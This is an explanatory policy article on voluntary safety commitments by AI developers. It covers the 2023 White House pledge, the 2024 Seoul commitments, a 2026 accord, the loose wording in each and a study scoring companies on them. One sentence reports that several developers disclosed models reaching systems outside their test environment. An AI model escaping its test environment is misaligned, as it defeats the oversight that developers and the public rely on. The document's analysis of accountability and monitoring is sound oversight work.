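# Vague voluntary commitments by AI developers, and how to hold developers to them

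## What AI developers have promised, and to whom

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that a company makes without any law requiring it, and that carries no penalty of its own. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have made several such promises to governments since July 2023. Sixteen companies made one set to the United States government in 2023 and 2024. Twenty made another to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea in 2024 and 2025, and six signed a third document alongside President Donald Trump in September 2026. The signatories have promised to look for dangerous abilities in their models before release, to protect the models from theft, to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do and, in the most demanding case, to hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and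 OpenAI have signed all three documents.

### Pledges, laws, contracts and standards

A pledge applies only to the companies that chose to sign it, whereas a law applies to every company within its scope, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, treat this as a key difference in how jurisdictions regulate AI companies. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties, for instance, while much of the world's AI policy relies on companies to follow government recommendations voluntarily.

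A contract is more like a pledge, since its parties also enter it by choice. But each party to a contract normally gives something in exchange for the other's promise, and can go to court if the other breaks it. The AI pledges list what the companies will do but nothing that a government owes them in return, so a government lacks the legal basis that a customer or business partner would have to sue over a broken promise.

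A technical standard, usually written by a standards body, specifies how to carry out a task or what a product must achieve. A good standard is precise enough for an outsider to check a product against it. Companies are generally free to ignore a standard until a law or contract requires it. In 2023, AI developers had few such standards to sign up to. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the first pledge, describes testing models for safety as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the signatories promised to help develop shared standards as well as adopt them.

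Governments have reasons to settle for a voluntary pledge. As Wang and colleagues point out, a company under a voluntary regime can try different ways of meeting a goal, aim at something other than keeping its legal risk low, and follow one approach across countries whose laws differ. The same freedom lets a company sign and then do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. The Biden administration, which obtained the first pledge, called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

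### The things the pledges concern

Nearly all the promises are about frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, but each pledge sets a different threshold. In July 2023, the signatories' promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. For companies that joined that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead used the signatory's own best model as the point of comparison. The definition that companies accepted at Seoul in 2024 includes models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model exactly as good as the strongest rival's would therefore have brought its developer substantial obligations under the Seoul wording but none under that of July 2023.

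Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished weights takes little of either, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House announcement of the second round of signatures, calls the weights "the most essential part of an AI system". Some developers choose to publish their weights, but the security promises concern weights that a company has not released.

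Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it do harm or fail. A red team might ask a model for help with a chemical weapon, have it look for weaknesses in software, or see whether it can copy itself. The 2023 signatories promised "significant attention" to these risks, among others. They promised both internal red-teaming, by the developer's own staff, and external red-teaming, by independent specialists.

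Developers usually report the results in a model card or system card, a document that describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. The 2023 signatories promised such a report for each significant new public release within the pledge's scope. These reports are often the main evidence outsiders have of what a company did.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a company has said it must add safeguards or stop. For example, it might be the point at which a model could guide someone with no scientific training through making a biological weapon. A company sets out its thresholds in its safety framework, its published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations also agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI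 risks*.

### From the White House to Seoul

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge on 21 July 2023, when they agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Several of the later signatories sell software built largely on other companies' models, and a promise to protect frontier model weights has little relevance to a company without a frontier model.

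The signatories of these White House commitments promised, in general terms, to red-team their models, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, prioritise research on social harms such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. President Biden later issued an executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were never undone.

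In November 2023 the UK government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The 28 governments present signed a non-binding declaration to cooperate on the risks of AI. Some developers separately agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that four major developers agreed, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to future models. The discrepancy may come from different ideas of what counted as agreement, which is a risk when promises are not set down in one signed text.

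The next summit, in Seoul, produced such a text. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine American companies among the 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Apple and most of the companies that had joined the White House commitments in September 2023 were not among the 16.

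The Seoul signatories restated the eight White House commitments almost item by item, as best practices they would follow. They also promised to assess risks across a model's whole life and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, according to the full text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, whereas the White House signatories had not accepted a deadline.

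That summit took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined just before it, which left them only days to meet the deadline. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them on 7 February as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

Computer Weekly reported that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher then leading an international scientific report on AI risks, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

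### The companies' own frameworks

The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are themselves pledges to the public. Some were published before the summit, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both in 2023. At Seoul, the companies agreed that a framework should include risk thresholds, safeguards to keep risks below them, and the steps the company would take if a model reached one.

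Each company that signed at Seoul in effect promised two governments that it would write a framework of further commitments. The company would decide what the framework contained, including its thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate". These frameworks are the most detailed of the pledges, but also the easiest for a company to change, because it only has to tell the public and give its reasons.

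### The 2026 accord

The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers ordinary frontier models, because "super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's contents to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside the test environment.

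Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Leaders of other large technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder and Palantir executives among them. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both earlier pledges. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which signed the accord, proposed it at a state dinner and then drafted it.

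On 4 October Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force", which is under the Director of National Intelligence and includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to agree on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI among the companies at that meeting.

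| Pledge and date | Promised to | Signatories | Deadline | Monitoring body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 to July 2024 | US government | 7, then 8 more, then Apple | None | None |
| Access for testing, Bletchley, November 2023 | UK government | 4 or 8, depending on the report | Before a model's release | None; the UK AI Safety Institute was to do the testing |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16, then 4 more in February 2025 | Safety framework by the Paris summit, February 2025 | None; some details go to home governments "as appropriate" |
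| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | The public | Each company alone | Differs by company | None in common |
| 2026 accord, 29 September 2026 | US government | 6 | First dates: 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No common auditor; each company's own auditor and board committee, and meetings with a federal task force |

### What it takes to hold a company to its word

People can be held to a promise only if it specifies an action, someone can check whether they took it, and there is a consequence if they didn't. A single AI pledge often meets one of these requirements but fails another.

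In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the first commitments "real" and "concrete". Wang and colleagues, who later tried to score companies on them, found the wording often vague, with no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit was more definite, because a signatory either had published one by then or had not, though it is harder to judge whether the framework was any good. But a company that promised to "prioritize" research on social harms could point to almost any spending on such research, since nobody has said how much would be enough or what the research should take priority over.

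Outsiders cannot check some promises, even specific ones. The White House signatories promised to limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it. An auditor inside the company could perhaps check that in an afternoon, but a journalist or researcher outside cannot check it at all, and a company has legitimate security reasons for not describing its defences in public. Wang and colleagues observe that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish evidence of what they had done. The White House set up no body to collect evidence on the other seven. The 2026 signatories have agreed to hire auditors, which could help, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing.

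Consequences are the rarest of the three. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company that breaks a pledge may still lose the trust of customers, staff or officials, but only if somebody notices the breach and cares enough to act on it. Even a government that received the promise may choose not to act. In late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had yet to give the UK's institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

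## How to read a pledge and find what it leaves open

Each of the eight commitments in the White House text of July 2023 has a heading and then a paragraph that mixes promises with statements of belief. In the paragraph on red-teaming, for instance, the companies "understand" that red-teaming is essential for building successful products. They cannot break that statement, because it doesn't commit them to do anything. The promises come further down, where the companies "commit" to something. To find the promises that can be checked, a reader can start by crossing out everything that the companies only understand, recognise or acknowledge.

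A pledge can commit companies to less than its heading suggests. The heading of the second commitment is about working toward sharing information on matters such as dangerous capabilities. In the paragraph below it, the companies commit to set up or join a forum for shared standards, which "can facilitate" the sharing of information. The word "can" creates no duty to share. A company that joined a forum and never told it anything about its models would arguably have kept the promise in the paragraph, though not the one in the heading.

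### Five questions for each clause

The same five questions apply to every promise: who must act, what they must do, by when, how anyone would measure it, and what evidence would show they did it. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit does fairly well on all five. Its numbered paragraphs describe what the framework should cover, and the published framework is itself the evidence.

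Few other clauses are as specific about who must act, what they must do, and by when. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the first signing that some of the White House commitments call for outside oversight without any detail on who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Many of the verbs ("invest", "support", "work toward") set no minimum, so even the smallest effort counts. The White House said the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but no clause sets a deadline for finishing anything.

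A pledge can include a standard that is of little use, as the clause on model weights does. The companies promise a programme for detecting insider threats that is "consistent with" the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The standard is therefore each company's own existing practice, and a company with poor security everywhere could meet it with poor security for its weights.

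The question about evidence matters most, because without an answer to it, the other answers are of little use to an outsider. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) takes three conditions for accountability from political theory: others can observe what an actor does (information), a competent body can require the actor to justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices as strong on all three. Makers submit their devices for review before sale, the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, advisory committees meet in public, and the agency can recall a product. This is one analyst's rating, but the order of the conditions is useful for reading a pledge, because a body with no information has nothing to question a company about and no basis for a penalty.

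### Four kinds of loose wording

A clause can seem to answer all five questions and still leave the company a lot of discretion. It can do this in four common ways, each of which gives the company a different excuse.

Vague wording sets no clear boundary between keeping a pledge and breaking it. The July 2023 signatories promised to store unreleased model weights in an "appropriately secure environment", which could mean anything from a locked server room to a facility built to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A company with any of the usual protections can claim that its environment is appropriate. If a critic argues that the protections are too weak, neither of them can point to a line in the text that settles the matter.

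Ambiguous wording can let a company choose the reading that suits it and claim in good faith that it complied. In the Seoul text archived by AGORA, companies promise to be open about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate" to the benefit to society. The phrase "to a degree disproportionate" may apply to both risk and commercial information, or only to commercial information. On the first reading, a company has to weigh the added risk against the public benefit before withholding information. On the second, any increase in risk is enough to justify withholding it.

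Discretionary wording lets a company decide what its pledge requires. The White House signatories promised to publish reports that include their safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Each company judges what is responsible, so one that publishes nothing about whether its model can help make a weapon can claim that publishing would have been irresponsible. Outsiders could not check that claim without seeing the results.

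Conditional wording makes a duty depend on something else happening first. Under the White House commitments, companies agree to mark AI-generated sound and images from systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed". A watermark is a signal hidden in the content that lets software recognise where it came from. This condition is particularly weak because the company controls when it is met and the text sets no date. A company could release several image generators with unmarked output and claim that the duty had not yet begun.

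A single qualifier can weaken a pledge in more than one way. When eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September 2023, the text had gained several qualifiers. Companies were now to give attention to risks such as biological weapons and hacking "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The company decides what is relevant, but red-teaming is one of the main ways to find out what a model can do. A company that skipped the biology tests because its model seemed to have no relevant ability might be wrong, and would have no test results to reveal the mistake.

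The September text also made red-teaming and information sharing subject to "contractual obligations", alongside laws and regulations. A company has more control over its contracts than over the laws that apply to it. If it had promised a customer or supplier confidentiality, it could cite that promise as a reason for not sharing information about a risk, even if it signed the contract after the pledge.

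Some evidence suggests that the wording makes pledges hard to judge consistently. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team independently scored companies against the White House commitments and disagreed on 117 of 480 judgments, about a quarter. They disagreed this often even though they had the whole range of company documents and had already broken the text into narrow questions. The team describes ambiguity in the wording, and in how it applied to each company, as a core source of the disagreement. Another source was that some companies published more detail than others, so the wording cannot explain all of it.

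### The promise to empower trust and safety teams

The seventh White House commitment contains perhaps the loosest sentence in the pledges. The companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" (the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content on a company's products), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and working to manage the risks of AI.

The company makes the promise, but it is unclear which team it concerns. At a company that also runs a social network, the trust and safety staff may spend most of their time on that network and little on AI. "Empowering" them could mean giving them more money, hiring more of them, showing them products before launch or letting them block a launch. The word "generally" makes the promise weaker still, because a company that weakened its team once could say that it usually supports it. The promise sets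 no deadline. It also sets no baseline, so a reader can't tell whether the team must have more power than it had before the company signed. The commitment on public reporting covers models, so the company doesn't have to publish anything about its staff.

Suppose three companies pledge to empower their trust and safety teams. One then doubles its team, another leaves its team unchanged, and the third dismisses half its team but lets the remaining staff veto product launches. All three could claim to have kept the promise. The third might even have the best claim, if "empowering" a team means giving it authority.

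This promise includes no test of whether a company has kept it, so Wang and colleagues had to write one to score it. They gave credit if a company publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. The test is reasonable, but what counts as "adequate" is still a matter of judgement, and the companies never agreed to the test. The researchers drew four of their 30 yes-or-no questions from the sentence and called all four exceptionally broad. They drew none from the promise to manage the risks of AI. Even protecting children could mean quite different things, such as preventing a model from producing abuse imagery or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. Wang and colleagues came to doubt whether commitments this general are meaningful at all.

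The heading is about prioritising research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy, but the sentence under it doesn't promise research on bias or discrimination. The companies only "recognize the importance" of avoiding harmful bias. A company could do everything in the sentence without funding any such research, and the text doesn't make clear whether the heading or the sentence is the actual promise.

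### Which models the White House commitments cover

A short statement of scope precedes the eight commitments and applies wherever a commitment mentions particular models. It deserves as much attention as the commitments themselves, because they don't require a developer to red-team a model outside that scope or publish a report on it. Those requirements also cover only "major" or "significant" public releases, so a company can leave out a powerful model that it uses only for internal work.

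The July 2023 commitments cover models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and give GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. "Current" may mean on the day the companies signed, which would fix the bar at its July 2023 level and cover almost every serious model since. It may instead mean on the day of each release, so that the bar rises whenever somebody releases a stronger model. The list of examples suggests a fixed bar, but the word "frontier" suggests a moving one, as does the companies' intention that the commitments last until regulation replaced them.

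The September scope replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This made sense for companies such as Cohere and IBM. If the July threshold rises with the industry frontier, a company that is always somewhat behind the leaders never releases a covered model, so the July pledge requires almost nothing of it.

| Release | July 2023, if the bar is fixed | July 2023, if the bar moves | September 2023 |
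|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful than every model on the market | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless the company has already produced something stronger |
| The company's best so far, but weaker than a rival's | Covered if more powerful than the 2023 models | Not covered | Covered |
| A cheaper model, weaker than the company's own best | Covered if more powerful than the 2023 models | Not covered | Not covered |

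The exception in the first row comes from the word "produced". The July comparison was with released models, whereas the September comparison is with any model the company has made. A company could keep its strongest model private and release a slightly weaker one that beat everything on the market, and under the September wording it would not have to red-team or report on the released model. This may be unintentional, but a literal reading allows it.

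Both versions compare models by their "overall" power. They therefore don't cover a model that is unusually good at biology or hacking if its overall power is below the threshold, even though those are among the abilities that the commitments specifically name for testing.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 shows how much depends on how a pledge is read. AllSides (2025), a site that collects news coverage, carries a report that OpenAI launched the model without the usual system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had said that it outperformed some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*, GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o, an earlier model, on a benchmark of software tasks in OpenAI's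 internal testing.

OpenAI signed the July version. If the threshold stayed at GPT-4 and its 2023 rivals, GPT-4.1 was probably above it and OpenAI owed a report, although a programming benchmark doesn't measure overall power. If the threshold had moved, OpenAI owed a report only if GPT-4.1 was more powerful than everything then available, and the company claimed only that it beat some of OpenAI's own models. The September wording would probably also have allowed OpenAI to release GPT-4.1 without a report, had it applied. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, but acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

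### The Seoul commitments, paragraph by paragraph

The Seoul text is better organised, with eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes: that companies manage the risks of their frontier models (paragraphs I to V), are accountable for doing so (VI), and are suitably open with outsiders (VII and VIII).

| Paragraph | What the company promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | Assessment before and during training is only "as appropriate" |
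| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model comes to them | Where the thresholds are |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy it | Who confirms the company's estimate of the remaining risk |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much |
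| VI | Adhere to I to V, with internal roles and resources | What counts as "sufficient" resources |
| VII | Be publicly transparent about I to VI | How much the exceptions let it withhold |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Whether outsiders are involved |

Several of these are promises to write something down. A company satisfies paragraph III by describing how it will choose its safeguards. Its duty to apply them comes only from paragraph VI, which commits it to adhere to the rest. Paragraph VIII is the extreme case, because a company that lets no outsider examine its models can comply by saying so.

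Under paragraph II, each company sets its own thresholds, but they should be in line with any relevant international agreement that its home government has joined. That provision would have mattered more if governments had agreed on thresholds first. The 27 nations that agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit, but China was not among them, according to Freshfields, a law firm. So even if those nations had agreed on thresholds, paragraph II would not have applied them to Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company.

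Other parts of paragraph II are firmer. A company should explain how it decided on its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A reader can check the company's framework for both. The paragraph also requires that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do this. A threshold as general as "unacceptable harm" fails this requirement if outsiders must be able to make the assessment, but almost any threshold meets it if only the company must.

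*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) takes the stricter view that people outside the company should be able to verify thresholds. It also warns of a conflict of interest, since a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below its own threshold.

That conflict is most serious for the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". This is the strongest promise in any of the pledges, and the only one that could make a company give up an entire product. But it applies only after the company has set a threshold, concluded that the model exceeds it, and concluded that no safeguard would bring the risk back down. A company might set its threshold at "substantial" help to a beginner making a biological weapon, then test its model and find that it gives some help. The company can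 decide that the help is less than substantial, or add a filter and decide that the filter is enough. An outsider sees only that the company released the model. To show a breach on the company's own terms, the outsider would more or less need a document in which the company admitted that the risk was too high and that no safeguard could lower it enough.

The text sets a deadline only for the safety framework, but that deadline appears to cover the framework's contents as well as its publication. Paragraph VIII refers to the safety framework "as described under I-VI", which implies that a document without thresholds, or without a plan for what to do when they are reached, isn't the framework the company promised. On this reading, a company could publish something called a safety framework on time and still miss the deadline.

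Paragraph VII allows exceptions to publication, but a company that withholds details from the public should still share them with trusted actors such as its home government. This is sensible, because information that is unsafe to publish can often still be shared with a few trusted parties. However, the company should share these details only "as appropriate", and the text doesn't require it to tell the public that it has withheld something or whom it told instead.

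### The case for loose wording

There can be good reasons for this looseness. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific the requirements on frontier AI developers should be, and defends general wording. It contrasts a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, with a principle, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. It is easier to tell whether a driver has obeyed the speed limit. But whoever writes a rule has to know in advance which behaviour is safe, and the rule can go out of date. Companies may also follow the letter of a rule and miss its purpose. The paper's example is Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests.

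Precise rules can disappoint, as they did in American nuclear regulation. Regulators first imposed specific requirements on nuclear power plants, but these were burdensome and failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, so from the 1990s the regulator moved towards broader principles. The comparison with AI has limits, because nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, whereas AI regulators have less.

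AI commitments are worded generally mainly because the science of measuring risk is immature. Schuett and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a rule requiring companies to have a policy like the Seoul frameworks should stay fairly abstract for now. The risks were poorly understood and changing, companies had only begun trying to set thresholds, there were no best practices for testing dangerous abilities, and experts disagreed about which safeguards would be enough. Testing is hard partly because some of a model's abilities may appear only with the right instructions, tools or extra training. The company that built the model usually knows best how to bring them out, so an official who fixed the test procedure in advance could easily choose a poor one.

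*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates what a precise pledge would require. A risk threshold might be that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. To use it, a company has to choose both numbers and then estimate how much its model changes criminals' behaviour. Capability thresholds are more common, and describe what the model can do but not how likely the harm is. They can also be difficult to set. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It instead kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations.

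Defenders can also point to differences among the signatories. The September 2023 text recognises that companies' responsibilities depend on their part in developing AI, and a single precise rule might not suit them all.

Confidentiality is another reason to leave details out of a pledge, since a public description of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and a list of dangerous abilities could help someone looking for them.

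Voluntary commitments can also be secured faster than legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (July 2023) observed that binding requirements would take time to pass, and that the commitments offered some accountability in the meantime. CNAS (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, noted that although there were only seven signatories, they included most of the actors with the relevant expertise. A government could therefore reach most of the frontier by getting seven companies to agree on a text, and general wording is easier to agree on.

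Finally, a general promise gives companies room to experiment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two purposes of a safety framework: helping a company learn to manage risks and work towards a consensus on how to do so, and letting outsiders hold the company responsible. The study finds that current frameworks are better suited to experimentation than to accountability. A reader who expects experimentation will be less troubled by loose wording than one who expects accountability.

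### Which gaps these reasons justify

These are good reasons to leave a threshold open in a text that many companies sign. Nobody in Seoul could have set one number for biological risk that was right for every signatory, and a wrong number might have done harm by making a dangerous model look acceptable. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks typically still lacked explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. That finding doesn't show why they lacked them. The science may have been too immature, or companies may have preferred not to commit to a number.

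Schuett and colleagues recommend putting general principles in binding law, with regulators and other outsiders closely overseeing how developers apply them, and with requirements likely becoming more specific over time. They assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and treat this as a reason for either precise rules or considerable oversight. A voluntary pledge with an open threshold and no overseer has neither, so their defence of general principles doesn't cover it.

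Even if the shared text leaves a threshold open, a company should set one in its own framework. It can publish its best current estimate and revise it as the science improves. Anthropic's list suggests that a company can identify the abilities that would make it add safeguards even while it is unsure exactly where to draw the line.

A missing deadline is much harder to justify. The companies already knew how to publish a report, open a reward scheme for people who find flaws, or name the person responsible for security, so they could have put a date on any of these. Immature science is a fair excuse when a company has promised something that nobody yet knows how to make. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that watermarks did not consistently survive tampering, so a fixed date for a robust one could have forced companies either to fail or to lower their standards. Differences between businesses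 might justify different dates. The argument from speed supports deadlines, because if a pledge is meant to protect the public until laws arrive, a promise that a company can fulfil at any time may do nothing during that period.

Confidentiality is the only one of the five reasons that bears directly on whether companies should report what they have done, and it justifies withholding particular details. A company can announce that an outside specialist checked the security of its model weights without revealing how that security works. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about weights could undermine their security, but they found at least one company that had published enough to satisfy each of their questions on the subject. Other companies could therefore probably disclose more than they do. Where even a summary would be dangerous, the company can report to a government body,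 as paragraph VII of the Seoul text provides for.

Schuett and colleagues make an exception for reporting. They think requirements to report on models and share information should likely be quite specific, because it is relatively clear what governments need to know and model cards are already common. They also favor specific requirements because companies that want to protect their intellectual property have a reason to disclose less than the public needs, though a company might cite the same concern to ask for a looser requirement.

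The need for experimentation is also a reason for companies to report their results. If ten companies each test for dangerous abilities in a different way and keep the results to themselves, each learns only from its own experiment, and the field gets no closer to the consensus the experiments were supposed to produce.

Companies may refuse to sign a voluntary pledge if governments ask for too much, and a precise pledge that nobody signs achieves nothing. But 16 companies accepted a deadline and a general duty of public transparency at Seoul, and four more joined only days before the deadline. It is harder to know whether as many would have signed without the exceptions in paragraph VII.

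## Scoring companies on the White House commitments

A loosely worded pledge is hard to enforce, but anyone can still grade companies on it by supplying the standards it leaves out. Wang and colleagues did this for all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They published a reason for every score, so readers can see where the standards came from and how much the results depend on them.

### From eight commitments to 480 judgments

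The researchers first divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, which are narrow yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the pledge. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators because it names seven things a company should report, while the one on rewarding outsiders who find flaws has only two. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators took 480 judgments.

Next, the team collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards, usage policies and safety frameworks as evidence. For every company and indicator, it also used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and to request links. The researchers then checked the linked documents themselves.

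The researchers scored each company only on information it had published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer, since each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. But a company can therefore raise its score just by describing its practices better, and a newspaper investigation can't lower it.

The team scored flagship models including OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. For Microsoft, it scored the company's own Phi-4, although Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service. For Palantir, it scored AIP, which is a software platform, not a model.

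Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 pairs and backed each score with a source and a quotation. When they disagreed, all four discussed the case and agreed on a final score. They developed the criteria during scoring, making them more specific as disagreements came up.

### Following one phrase to its scores

The researchers give two versions of their test for the promise to empower trust and safety teams. Both require a company to name such a team publicly. The main text then accepts either adequate resources or authority, while the detailed list of criteria requires both.

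Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team conducts ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launch. Inflection's safety team has the authority to block malicious users and add safeguards.

Several of the 14 companies that failed had something similar. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, Cohere had a Responsibility Council and Apple had a Responsible AI team. Salesforce had paid for research staff to focus on trust and responsible AI, which seems to count as a resource. The study gave OpenAI and Cohere zeros because their documents didn't mention a trust and safety team, but it gave Inflection the point for what it calls a "safety team". A company may therefore have lost a point because of the name it chose.

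Google and Inflection, the two companies that passed, differed most clearly from the rest in having published a description of what their teams could do.

### The results

The scores in the study's appendix add up to 255 out of 480 points, or 53%. The longer version of the study gives the average as 52%, and the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%. These differences are too small to matter, but some companies' scores also vary within the study, so the table below uses the appendix. The table's last two columns concern points that the team awarded by default because it thought a question didn't apply to the company.

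| Company | Points out of 30 | Score | Default points | Score without those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | 0 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | 4 | 76.9% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | 0 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | 0 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | 1 | 65.5% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | 0 | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | 4 | 46.2% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% | 4 | 42.3% |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | 4 | 42.3% |
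| Palantir | 14 | 46.7% | 7 | 30.4% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | 4 | 34.6% |
| Adobe | 11 | 36.7% | 0 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | 4 | 26.9% |
| Scale AI | 11 | 36.7% | 4 | 26.9% |
| Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% | 0 | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | 0 | 13.3% |

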